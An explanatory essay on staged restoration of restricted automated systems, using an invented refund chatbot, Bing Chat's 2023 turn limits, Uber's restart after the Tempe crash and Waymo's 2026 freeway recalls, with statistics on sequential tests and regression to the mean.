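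Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, are a weaker indicator. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found that such models could help plan tests. Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper against basing safety claims on extrapolating the trend. The count also depends on the driver and the route. If a company tells its drivers to intervene later, disengagements will fall even though the software hasn't changed.

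Near misses are most useful when they come from the same fault as the incidents, such as when a car enters a closed lane but stops before reaching the workers. A company can check whether the two are linked by defining the near miss in advance and counting it in the logs of several older versions. If the versions with more near misses per lane closure also had more incidents per lane closure, near misses are worth counting for the new version.

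## Restoring scope in stages

A restricted system can't produce much of the operating record that would justify restoring it. A staged rollout addresses this by letting the operator use the results of each small step to decide on the next. The operator also has an advantage over engineers releasing ordinary software, because it already knows a fault to look for.

### Designing the steps

Before each stage, the operator has to decide how to widen the scope, how long the stage will last, what to measure, who approves the next stage, and which result would reverse the current one.

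Suppose a large online shop has a chatbot that handles 50,000 refund requests a day. In one conversation in 1,000 it pays someone who isn't owed anything, so the shop takes away its power to pay and has employees handle refunds. Engineers repair the chatbot and believe they have cut the rate tenfold, to one in 10,000. The shop could restore the power like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Customers | Supervision | Length | Widen if | Go back if |
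| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | An employee approves each refund before the chatbot pays it | A week or more | A sequential test (explained below) reaches its upper limit | The test reaches its lower limit |
| 2 | The same 1% | Employees check every conversation the next day | Two weeks | At most two wrong refunds | A third wrong refund |
| 3 | 10% | Employees check 500 random conversations a day | Two weeks | At most two wrong refunds in the sample | A third in the sample |
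| 4 | Everyone | The same daily sample | Permanent | | A third in the sample within two weeks |

At any stage, the shop takes the payment power away entirely if the chatbot reveals one customer's address to another.

Only the supervision changes between stages 1 and 2, and the main change between stages 2 and 3 is the number of customers. If the shop changed everything at once and wrong refunds rose, it would struggle to tell why. Stage 2 covers 7,000 conversations. An unimproved chatbot would pay about seven wrong refunds over that many conversations and would have only a 3% chance of passing. If the repair works as well as the engineers believe, the chatbot has a 97% chance of passing. Someone who is accountable for wrong payments and gains nothing from an early launch, such as the head of fraud prevention, should approve each step.

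Judging the chatbot only against its own earlier record would be risky. Google's engineers warn that time is one of the biggest sources of change in any such measurement. If fraudsters target the shop that week, a well-repaired chatbot could look worse than the old one. The employees who handle the other 99% of requests are a better comparison because they face the same fraudsters on the same days. The shop also needs a fixed limit, in case the chatbot and the employees both do badly.

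Google recommends ranking measures by how clearly they indicate a problem for users, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Engineers start with the clearest ones, such as crashes, and leave subtler ones for larger stages. Tracking too many measures causes frequent false alarms. If 20 unrelated measures each raised a false alarm 5% of the time, 64% of stages would have at least one, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

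A stage also has to last long enough for mistakes made during it to show up. If the shop discovers some wrong refunds only when an empty parcel arrives ten days later, a one-week stage will end before any of them are found.

### What a small stage can detect

If a fault occurs in a share q of conversations, independently each time, the chance that it occurs at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

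| The fault occurs once in | 1,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations | 300,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

A canary, the small first release, finds frequent faults within hours but seldom catches rare ones. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a canary lasting from a few hours to a day, which is long enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes. Later stages, at 10%, 50% and 100% of users, allow finer comparisons. Canaries are well worth using for ordinary software. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports that the navigation company Waze estimates they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

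Suppose the shop's chatbot also has an unknown fault that makes it reveal a customer's address once in 100,000 conversations. Stages 1 and 2 cover about 10,500 conversations, so they have a 10% chance of exposing the fault. Stage 3 covers 70,000 and has a 50% chance. That leaves a 45% chance that the chatbot returns to all customers before the fault has occurred once. Six days at full scale, or 300,000 conversations, would have a 95% chance of exposing it. These figures assume that someone notices every leak. If people notice only half of them, stage 3's chance falls from 50% to 30%.

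Running the canary longer hardly helps, since at 1% of traffic it would take 600 days to reach 300,000 conversations. It also wouldn't protect the first victim, because a leak can't be detected until someone's address has leaked. The small stage does reduce the harm between the leak and the response. If a complaint takes a week to reach the engineers, the chatbot would leak another 3.5 addresses on average at full scale, but only 0.035 at 1%.

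Google's arithmetic for canary releases leaves out the impact of incidents such as a data leak, according to a footnote. A leaked address may put someone in danger even if the fault reaches only 1% of customers.

For rare severe faults, the shop has to deliberately create the conditions in which they could occur. It could run 300,000 simulated conversations before stage 1, including many in which a customer tries to get someone else's details. It could also send copies of real requests to the repaired chatbot and discard the answers. Google warns that both methods can go wrong in systems that store information or handle money. Artificial traffic on a billing system might charge real customers, and here it might pay real refunds, so the shop would have to disconnect the payment system first.

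### Checking the results as they come in

Checking a stage regularly and widening as soon as the results look good raises the risk of widening by mistake. Suppose the shop checks after every 1,000 conversations and widens as soon as wrong refunds are so rare that an unimproved chatbot would do that well less than 5% of the time. The risk of widening by mistake is below 5% at any single check, but one lucky result is enough to trigger widening, and each check is another chance for one. Over 14 checks the risk reaches about 12%, and it keeps rising for as long as the shop keeps checking.

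The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test, which HackerNoon's *Mastering the Mixture Sequential Probability Ratio Test (mSPRT) for A/B Testing* describes as a choice between accepting, rejecting and continuing to sample. After each conversation, the shop calculates how much more probable its results so far would be if the repair had worked than if it had done nothing. With k wrong refunds in n conversations, the ratio is approximately

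0.1ᵏ × e^(0.0009n).

Each clean conversation raises the ratio by about 0.09%, and each wrong refund divides it by ten. The shop also chooses how often it can accept being wrong. If it accepts a 5% risk of widening an unimproved chatbot and a 5% risk of reversing a repaired one, it widens when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and reverses when it falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Between the two limits it continues. In practice, the rule looks like this:

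| Wrong refunds so far | Widen after this many conversations | Reverse if they all came within the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,270 | Never |
| 1 | 5,830 | Never |
| 2 | 8,380 | 1,840 |
| 3 | 10,940 | 4,400 |

In stage 1, the wrong refunds are the ones that employees refuse to approve, so the shop can safely wait for a second or third. At 500 conversations a day, it can widen the AI's scope on the seventh day at the earliest. The shop can check as often as it likes without raising the 5% risk, because Wald's limits already account for a check after every conversation.

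The test also needs fewer conversations on average than a fixed-length test with similar error rates. It needs about 4,200 on average if the repair worked and 2,500 if it did nothing, while the fixed-length test would need 6,300 and would pass the chatbot if it made at most two wrong refunds. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, from TU Berlin, states the theorem that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average in either case.

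The shop has to choose the two rates it wants to tell apart before it starts. Statsig's *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, the manual of a commercial testing tool, also requires this. If the true rate lies between them, at one in 2,500 for instance, the result is close to chance, so the shop should decide beforehand whether it would accept such a rate. The test also treats conversations as independent, so if one fraudster finds a trick and uses it three times in an afternoon, the shop may reverse the restoration because of a single fault.

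### Bing's chat limits

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, for people admitted from a waiting list. Some users held very long conversations, a few lasting two hours, and the chatbot's replies became erratic. On February 17 Microsoft limited each chat to five turns, where a turn is one question and its answer, and each user to 50 turns a day. It then raised the limits in steps. The technology site Neowin covered the increases in a series of reports, from *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) to *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns* (2023).

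| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day | Reason or evidence Microsoft gave | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Long chats can confuse the model | Microsoft |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats | Microsoft |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | No figures | Neowin |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | No figures | Neowin |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 | No figures | Neowin |
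| March 8 | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality of experience" | Neowin |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | No figures | Neowin |
| March 26 | 20 | 200 | A weekend test "to see how things go" | Neowin |
| Later | 30 | 300 | No figures | Microsoft |

At the start, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. These figures show how few people the limit would inconvenience, but not how often the chatbot went wrong on the sixth turn or the sixteenth. Microsoft also based the February 21 increase on demand, according to the company's *The new Bing and Edge*. After that, the public record includes assurances and shows that time passed, but it gives no error rates.

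A period without incidents was poor evidence that the next increase was safe, because each increase allowed longer chats than the previous stage had. If the chatbot started to go wrong around turn 12, it could behave perfectly at limits of six, eight and ten turns. The useful measure would have been the share of bad replies at each turn number in test conversations longer than the current limit.

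Microsoft had a tool that could have produced results on longer chats. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a system in which one program simulates the user, Bing answers, and GPT-4 labels any harmful content using guidelines that staff had checked against human labels. Microsoft says it updated its measurements each time the product changed. It may well have had internal results on longer chats, but it doesn't appear to have published any, nor a threshold for raising the limits.

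Microsoft was also changing the chatbot daily. While the limit was six turns, it loosened some behaviors that had made replies too constrained or defensive. On the day it raised the limit to 15 turns, it was also testing shorter, faster replies in one mode. A week of good results at one limit therefore partly reflected an older version of the chatbot.

The steps were still defensible, because most of the harm was strange or unpleasant replies and Microsoft could quickly lower a limit again. In early March it accidentally lowered the limit from eight turns to six for about a day.

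The bigger failure came before the launch. Willison points out that a user had reported Bing's misbehavior in a public support thread on November 23, 2022, during an earlier, quiet test in India and possibly elsewhere. The small test had exposed the problem, but Microsoft apparently didn't act on the report in time, which is why each stage needs someone assigned to read incoming reports.

### Uber's return to Pittsburgh

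On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software never recognized her as a pedestrian, and the employee who was supposed to be watching the road was streaming a television show. Uber stopped its public tests the next day. Pennsylvania let it return to the road with people driving, and in December it authorized autonomous tests again. Uber restarted them on December 20 with a much smaller scope:

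| | Before the crash | At the restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where | Several cities, including five routes around Tempe | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Hours | Day and night | Daylight on weekdays |
| Weather | Most weather, except heavy rain and snow | No bad weather |
| Employees in the car | One | Two |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off in autonomous mode | On |
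| Cars | 40 at the Tempe site alone | Two |

The details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Becic's *Vehicle Automation Report* (2019) for the NTSB, the Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018), and The Drive's *Uber Self-Driving Cars Are Back on Public Roads Since Fatal Crash*.

Uber had better evidence for restarting than Microsoft published for most of its steps. It had changed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It then replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, the new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation showed that the fix worked for only one crash, and Uber ran it itself.

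Volvo tested its own emergency braking more thoroughly by simulating 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might do worse.

In *Uber To Resume Autonomous Vehicle Testing In Pittsburgh*, CBS News quotes a spokeswoman for Pennsylvania's transportation department saying that Uber "met our guidelines", which were not legally binding. The department did not announce a test that Uber had passed. The guidelines required only one backup driver at speeds up to 25 mph, so Uber did more than they required. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith was glad that Uber had asked for permission, but he objected to its stock phrase that it had "every confidence" in its team. He told a reporter that the company needed "more circumspection and second-guessing", according to Stanford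 CIS.

The low speed limited what Uber could learn. Before the crash, the software had waited one second before braking hard, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent stops. After Uber removed this delay, it told investigators that false alarms hadn't increased at speeds up to 25 mph. At 45 mph, the car has to judge hazards from much further away, because it needs about 22 meters to stop with the braking force that police measured at the crash site, compared with 7 meters at 25 mph. Uber would have needed new tests before it could raise the speed.

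The loop was also too small to reveal rare hazards. Uber's fleet had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times before it happened. Two cars each doing 80 laps every weekday would need about 14 months to complete that many laps. The loop could still test whether the new procedures worked, such as the division of tasks between the two employees.

When the NTSB reported on the crash in November 2019, Uber was still on the same loop with the same speed limit after eleven months. This time, the company had not widened the scope just because time had passed. But the NTSB's account of Uber's changes doesn't include any result that would have let the company leave the loop, so outsiders couldn't judge how close it was.

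### Removing the supervisor

A human supervisor can prevent harm while the system is on trial and record mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the 4brad blog post *Uber declares itself devoted to safety*, Brad Templeton argues that to return to the road, Uber needed to show that its safety drivers and their procedures were good enough to catch the car's mistakes. The car didn't have to be perfect, because nobody had a perfect car.

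A clean record under supervision is a record of the system and the supervisor together:

incidents = mistakes by the system × share that the supervisor misses.

Suppose the software makes ten dangerous mistakes per 100,000 miles and the supervisor catches 95% of them, leaving 0.5 incidents per 100,000 miles. Removing the supervisor would raise the rate to ten, a twentyfold increase, even though the software is unchanged. To estimate the unsupervised rate, the company has to count the interventions and replay each one in simulation to see what the car would have done if nobody had stepped in.

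The share of mistakes that the supervisor catches can also change. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at detecting failures when an automated system rarely fails. Supervision therefore becomes less reliable just as the company gains confidence. In the example, suppose engineers make the software ten times better, so that it makes one mistake per 100,000 miles, but the bored supervisor now catches only 70% of mistakes. Incidents per 100,000 miles fall from 0.5 to 0.3, a 40% drop, even though the software makes 90% fewer mistakes.

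Uber's operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the final trip, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

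In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, in effect moving up a stage. It said that a new tablet had made it easier to record events, and that using one operator let it run more cars. Neither reason is evidence that one person would watch the road as well as two.

For the restart, Uber treated the person supervising the car as a part of the system that could also fail and needed testing. It assigned one employee to watch the road and another to record events and serve as a backup observer. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, moved its safety staff out of the operations department, and let any employee request a halt to testing.

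The online shop can test its supervisors more directly by mixing 100 refund requests it knows are wrong into the queue. If they catch 80 of these and also reject eight wrong refunds in real traffic, the chatbot probably proposed about ten wrong refunds in that traffic.

Even a good estimate may become inaccurate once the approval step is removed, because customers can react to the change. Fraudsters may avoid a shop where a person looks at every refund, then return once they learn that the chatbot pays immediately. This is a good reason to limit stage 2 to the same 1% of customers and have employees check every conversation the next day. The checks come too late to stop a wrong refund, but they show how the chatbot performs without a supervisor while few customers can reach it.

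## Waymo's freeway restrictions of 2026

Waymo restricted, repaired and restored its freeway service in 2026, and then had to restrict it again. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after driving millions of freeway miles with employees and guests in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Waymo (2025). The best record of events in spring 2026 is the July 2 version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in. Most of the public record for November consists of statements that Waymo and the California DMV gave to the press.

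| Date in 2026 | Event | Driverless freeway service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted after the committee meetings that began on April 20 |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted from May 19 |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 driving systems | Restricted |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software | Restricted |
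| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations | Partly restored |
| June 29 | Every driverless car has the new software | Partly restored |
| July 29 | Public freeway rides return, first in Phoenix | Widening by city |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame | Open |
| November 6 | A car tries to get past a police traffic break in San Francisco | Open |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Paused nationwide |
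| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls | Paused nationwide |

### The April restriction

The cars in Phoenix drove past signs showing that a ramp was closed. The closures were planned, so a company with good information about roadworks could have routed its cars around them. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about the six entries on April 20, the same day the company restricted its cars because of floods. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had introduced operational mitigations, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". That sounds more like containment than a repair of the driving software, although the filing doesn't describe the measures in any detail.

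Waymo doesn't appear to have announced this restriction at the time. It became public with the June recall, when Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentioned it, but many later reports describe only the May pause. The filing lists both restrictions but gives no area, end date or test result for the first.

The American Bazaar (2026) and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* both reported that the April restriction applied only in Phoenix. This would explain why Waymo's cars were on Bay Area freeways on May 18 and why the press counted only one spring pause. However, the filing is also consistent with a wider restriction that Waymo had lifted by that date. If the restriction covered only Phoenix, Waymo treated the problem as local, and within a month its cars were entering closed lanes in another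 state.

The criterion for lifting the restriction was that the mitigations were in place, which Waymo could meet without showing that a car would recognize a closure without advance information. Engineers could have tested this by replaying the six entries in simulation with the advance information removed, leaving the car only the signs and cones to go by. They could then have added a reason to change lanes, such as a truck braking ahead.

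A test like this might well have exposed the fault behind the May 18 entries, when seven cars drove between the cones separating their lane from a closed one. In its filing, Waymo attributes the entries to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. The braking truck is easier to think of in hindsight, but Waymo could have thought of the first part of the test beforehand, because its cars had just failed to recognize closures six times.

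### The May restriction and the recall

Waymo reacted faster the second time. Its committee met on May 19, the day after the entries, and restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". This criterion was stricter than April's because it required Waymo to explain the causes as well as develop a countermeasure.

The public learned much less. Waymo said it had paused freeway operations to integrate "recent technical learnings" into its software, but cited no specific incident (SFist, 2026). A passenger's video of a frightening ride through a construction zone was already circulating. The number of entries became public only with the recall, about a month after the pause began.

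Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to recall every Waymo car capable of driverless freeway driving. NHTSA's reply to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the freeway restriction as the interim measure and the remedy as still under development. The reply is dated June 17, a day after Waymo began installing the new software, but it responds to a report that Waymo had dated June 12.

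The July 2 version of the filing describes the finished remedy. The new software was supposed to:

- recognize freeway construction zones better
- give them more priority over other freeway hazards
- slow the car down when it detects that it may be in one
- respond better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in one

Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one anyway. In principle, this is a good remedy because it addresses both faults Waymo had named and limits the danger if a car still gets in.

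However, Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both the June 17 and July 2 versions. The description of the defect mentions wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize the zone. Different cars may have failed in different ways, or Waymo may not have been able to tell which fault was responsible. Either way, nobody outside the company can check whether it had found the root causes, which was its condition for resuming.

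Waymo publicly provided only a description of the fix and its installation dates. The filing doesn't include a simulation pass rate, the number of closures the updated cars had handled, or a comparison with the old software. NHTSA required eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, but a report that counts repaired vehicles would have shown 100% from June 29 onwards, including the day three of them drove into the closure on US 101.

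### Did freeway driving resume in June or July?

According to the filing, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25, but the press reported a return more than a month later. On July 29, Waymo posted that it was gradually resuming freeway routes, starting that day in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). Riders could join an interest list and wait for approval. A spokesperson said cars would return to freeways in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

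The two dates probably refer to different things. "Freeway operations" can include driverless trips without paying passengers, while the July announcement was about the public. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said "we are welcoming riders on freeways again", according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Waymo often starts with its own staff, as it did before the 2025 freeway launch and plans to do for driverless service in four new cities (Waymo, 2026). If it followed this pattern in June, employees rode on freeways for about five weeks before the public did. No public document confirms this, and the company hasn't published how many cars drove on freeways in those weeks, or where.

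Five weeks was too short for a clean record to show much. The filing lists no entry before April 11, so the faulty software had served the public on freeways for about five months before the first listed failure. Counting each day with entries as one occasion gives a rough estimate of three occasions in about six months, or one every 60 days. At that rate, the old software would have had a 57% chance (e^(−34/60)) of producing no entries in the 34 days from June 25 to July 29, and a 19% chance of producing none in the 99 days from July 29 to November 5.

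These figures are based on the same amount of freeway driving as before. If only employees were riding, there was probably much less driving, so a clean record would have been even weaker evidence.

Waymo also restored freeway rides city by city and rider by rider, which limited how many people would be exposed if something went wrong, when it should have limited the cars' exposure to construction, the hazard they had mishandled. It told TechCrunch that it was resuming across its entire service area, "including areas with construction", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. Cars could therefore encounter construction as soon as a city reopened, apart from any planned closures that Waymo routed them around.

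Waymo could instead have widened the scope in stages, starting with the least hazardous conditions. In the first stage, driverless cars would use only freeways with no scheduled work, while cars with a specialist at the wheel drove through construction zones. Driverless cars would then enter construction zones in daylight, and finally at night. At each stage, Waymo would count closures handled correctly, including those where the specialist had to step in. This would have been slower, and some riders had already reported switching to services such as Uber during the pause, according to Gizmodo.

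### November

On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Most accounts treat this as one incident, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a summary of press reports, describes the cars entering on separate occasions. Three separate failures would suggest that the fault occurs more often than a single cluster would.

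By then every driverless car had received the June software, so Waymo can't attribute the recurrence to cars still waiting for the update. There are at least two possible explanations. The June software may never have handled this kind of closure, or a later update may have undone part of the fix. Engineers could distinguish between them by replaying the US 101 closure with both the June and November software. If both versions drive into it, the June fix was incomplete. If only the November version does, Waymo needs better regression tests. It would also help to know whether the three cars slowed down once inside the closure, as the June software was supposed to make them do.

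The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

This second incident was at most loosely connected to the recall. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway, so tests limited to construction zones would have missed this failure. One speculative link between the two failures is that the software treats both cones and slow police cars as obstacles to get around rather than as instructions.

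Waymo was slower to restrict service than it had been in May. It stopped commercial freeway rides on November 11, according to a spokesperson cited in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). That was six days after the US 101 entries, compared with one day in May. Waymo may have taken smaller steps in between, such as keeping cars away from that stretch of road, but it hasn't announced any. A second failure after a repair should normally lead to a faster response than the first, because a fluke is then a less likely explanation and the repair has proved unreliable.

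On the same day, the California DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order applies only in California, so Waymo's pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was voluntary. Neither side has said publicly whether Waymo decided to pause before or after it learned of the order. The order became public on November 17, according to Potter.

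The press called this Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. If the April restriction is included, it was the third time the company or its regulator had limited freeway driving. Both counts are right if that restriction applied only in Phoenix.

Banning the cars from all freeways prevents many safe trips, but a narrower order would have been hard to rely on. If the DMV had barred them only from freeway construction zones, compliance would have depended on the cars recognizing those zones, which they had failed to do.

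### Waymo's position and the regulator's

In its defense, Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries in the spring events, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, or in the construction zone entries on US 101. It called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports. The company also points to its low overall crash rate and notes that it restricted freeway driving voluntarily in the spring and, outside California, in November. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

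The DMV found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's vehicles kept entering zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed the May 18 entries.

The lack of collisions is limited evidence of safety because the spring filing and the DMV's account add up to only 16 entries. If each entry had the same independent chance of causing a collision, 16 without one would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 17% per entry. The entries came in clusters, so the true uncertainty is larger. Whether a car hits a worker also depends partly on where the worker is standing, which Waymo doesn't control.

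To judge whether the incidents were isolated, we would need to know how many freeway closures Waymo's updated cars had passed by November 5, which Waymo hasn't published. Three entries would be a failure rate of one in 10,000 if the cars had passed 30,000 closures, but one in 100 if they had passed 300. Waymo should be able to estimate the total by matching its cars' routes against road agencies' records of lane closures.

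The DMV has the stronger argument. Waymo had told NHTSA that it had a remedy, every car had it, and the same kind of failure happened again on a freeway in the same region. Another description of improved software therefore shouldn't be enough, even though the remedy may have greatly reduced the failure rate per closure.

The state's order allows Waymo's supervised testing, which can provide better evidence if the company counts each entry the specialist prevents as a failure.

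### What California now asks

The restriction stays in force until Waymo demonstrates that it "has taken effective corrective actions", according to Groveman's statement to the Associated Press, carried by ABC News. The word "effective" makes this more demanding than the state's written rule, which requires a company to describe how it has addressed the deficiencies. Sataua and Potter both report that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The DMV hasn't given a timeline or publicly specified a test, mileage or maximum failure rate.

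Waymo acknowledged a new defect when it announced two more recalls on November 20 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One is for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other is for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. An earlier report gave 3,871, the same figure as in the June recall, so it may have reused the old number.

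In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) reports that the filing on closed lanes counts 11 entries and has no final fix. That count can't include all 13 spring entries, but it must include more than the three on US 101. If all 11 happened after the summer update, the failure was much more common than the DMV's account of November suggests, and Waymo probably had warnings before November 5.

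The two recalls may not cover everything the DMV wants. Waymo says they concern closed freeway lanes and intersections with manual traffic control. A police traffic break on a freeway is neither, so Waymo could complete both recalls and still have to show the state how its cars respond to moving police vehicles.

While the closed-lane recall is open, the DMV could presumably use its recall power to take the cars off surface streets too, but it doesn't appear to have done so. As of early December, Waymo's driverless cars were still on surface streets and off freeways in every market, and neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a date for their return to freeways.

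The DMV has to decide how many failures it would accept before anyone can judge whether Waymo's cars "reliably" detect construction zones. Suppose the fleet would meet 50 freeway closures a day and the DMV would tolerate one car entering a closure per year (both numbers are invented). The cars could then fail at no more than one closure in 18,250. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 55,000 closures without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Its supervised test cars would take 18 months to reach that total if they met 100 closures a day.

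Waymo could reduce the testing burden by combining repair with containment. If it used road agencies' schedules to keep driverless cars away from nine in ten closures, those cars would meet only five a day. The test cars could then finish in about eight weeks, as long as they kept driving through closures. They would have to concentrate on unscheduled closures, such as lanes that police close after a crash, because the driverless cars would still meet those.

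## Whether a scope reduction shows that risk has changed

Waymo's driverless cars haven't entered a freeway closure since mid-November, but they haven't been on a freeway either. To see which part of a risk has changed, it helps to split expected harm by condition:

expected harm = sum over all conditions of (exposure × incident rate × severity).

The conditions could be road types, hours of the day or topics of conversation, and severity is the average harm per incident. Cutting places, hours or users changes exposure. To change the incident rate within a condition, the operator has to repair the system or add a supervisor who can step in. Lowering the top speed changes exposure but can also make crashes rarer and less severe.

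Take a robotaxi fleet that drives a million miles a month (all numbers invented):

| Road type | Miles | Incidents per million miles | Expected incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streets | 900,000 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Freeways | 100,000 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If the operator takes the cars off freeways, expected incidents fall by 62.5%, to 1.8, and the overall rate drops from 4.8 to 2.0 per million miles. The operator could truthfully publish both figures, although neither road type has become safer. If an average freeway incident does five times as much harm as a street incident, expected harm falls by 89%, a real benefit that lasts only as long as the restriction.

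The overall rate can also mislead when the restriction ends, because it can rise even if the cars have become safer. Suppose engineers cut the freeway rate from 30 to 10 and the cars return to freeways. The expected overall rate is then 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 incidents per million miles, 40% higher than during the ban.

### Regression to the mean

Operators and regulators usually impose restrictions after a run of incidents, which is partly due to chance. Suppose a fleet averages two incidents a month and its operator restricts it after a month with five. If incidents occur independently, a month with five or more happens by chance alone about once every 19 months. The following month will have fewer than five about 95% of the time, and two on average, even if the restriction has no effect. The operator will probably see a large drop and credit the restriction.

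Road safety researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because cities tend to put safety measures on roads that have just had crashes. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias* (2017) gives the example of a city that picks ten roads with one death each and then changes nothing. As an illustration, suppose the city has 100 equally dangerous roads and ten deaths a year, each on a different road. The next year, it should expect about one death on the ten selected roads, a 90% drop, and about nine on the other 90, which had none the year before. If the city uses those other roads as its comparison, doing nothing looks even more effective.

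*Evidence Over Ideology* (2026), a study of traffic schemes in London, found that three of the areas had high collision counts before the schemes began, between the 85th and 90th percentiles of the comparison areas. London Fields, for example, had eight collisions in five and a half months. Collisions in these areas would therefore probably have fallen somewhat without any scheme. The study corrects for this with an empirical Bayes estimate, a weighted average of an area's own count and the typical count elsewhere.

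The same correction works for the fleet with five incidents. Suppose nobody knows its true average, but the averages of comparable fleets are spread around two a month with a standard deviation of one. On standard assumptions, the fleet's own month gets a weight of one third, and the estimate is

(2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 5) = 3 incidents a month.

If the next month has two incidents, the operator should compare that with three rather than five. But the method needs comparable fleets. The London study's basic version doesn't adjust for road type, traffic or the number of junctions. The method is even harder to apply to robotaxis, because hardly any companies publish their driverless mileage.

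Luck is a less plausible explanation when engineers know why the incidents happened. If five cars fail in the same way the day after an update, nobody should expect the problem to go away by itself.

A change in reporting rules can also produce a false improvement. IIHS notes that until a federal amendment took effect in 2025, self-driving companies had to log very minor events as crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. If a restriction began around that time, reported crashes could have fallen even if the cars drove as before.

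### Lost data

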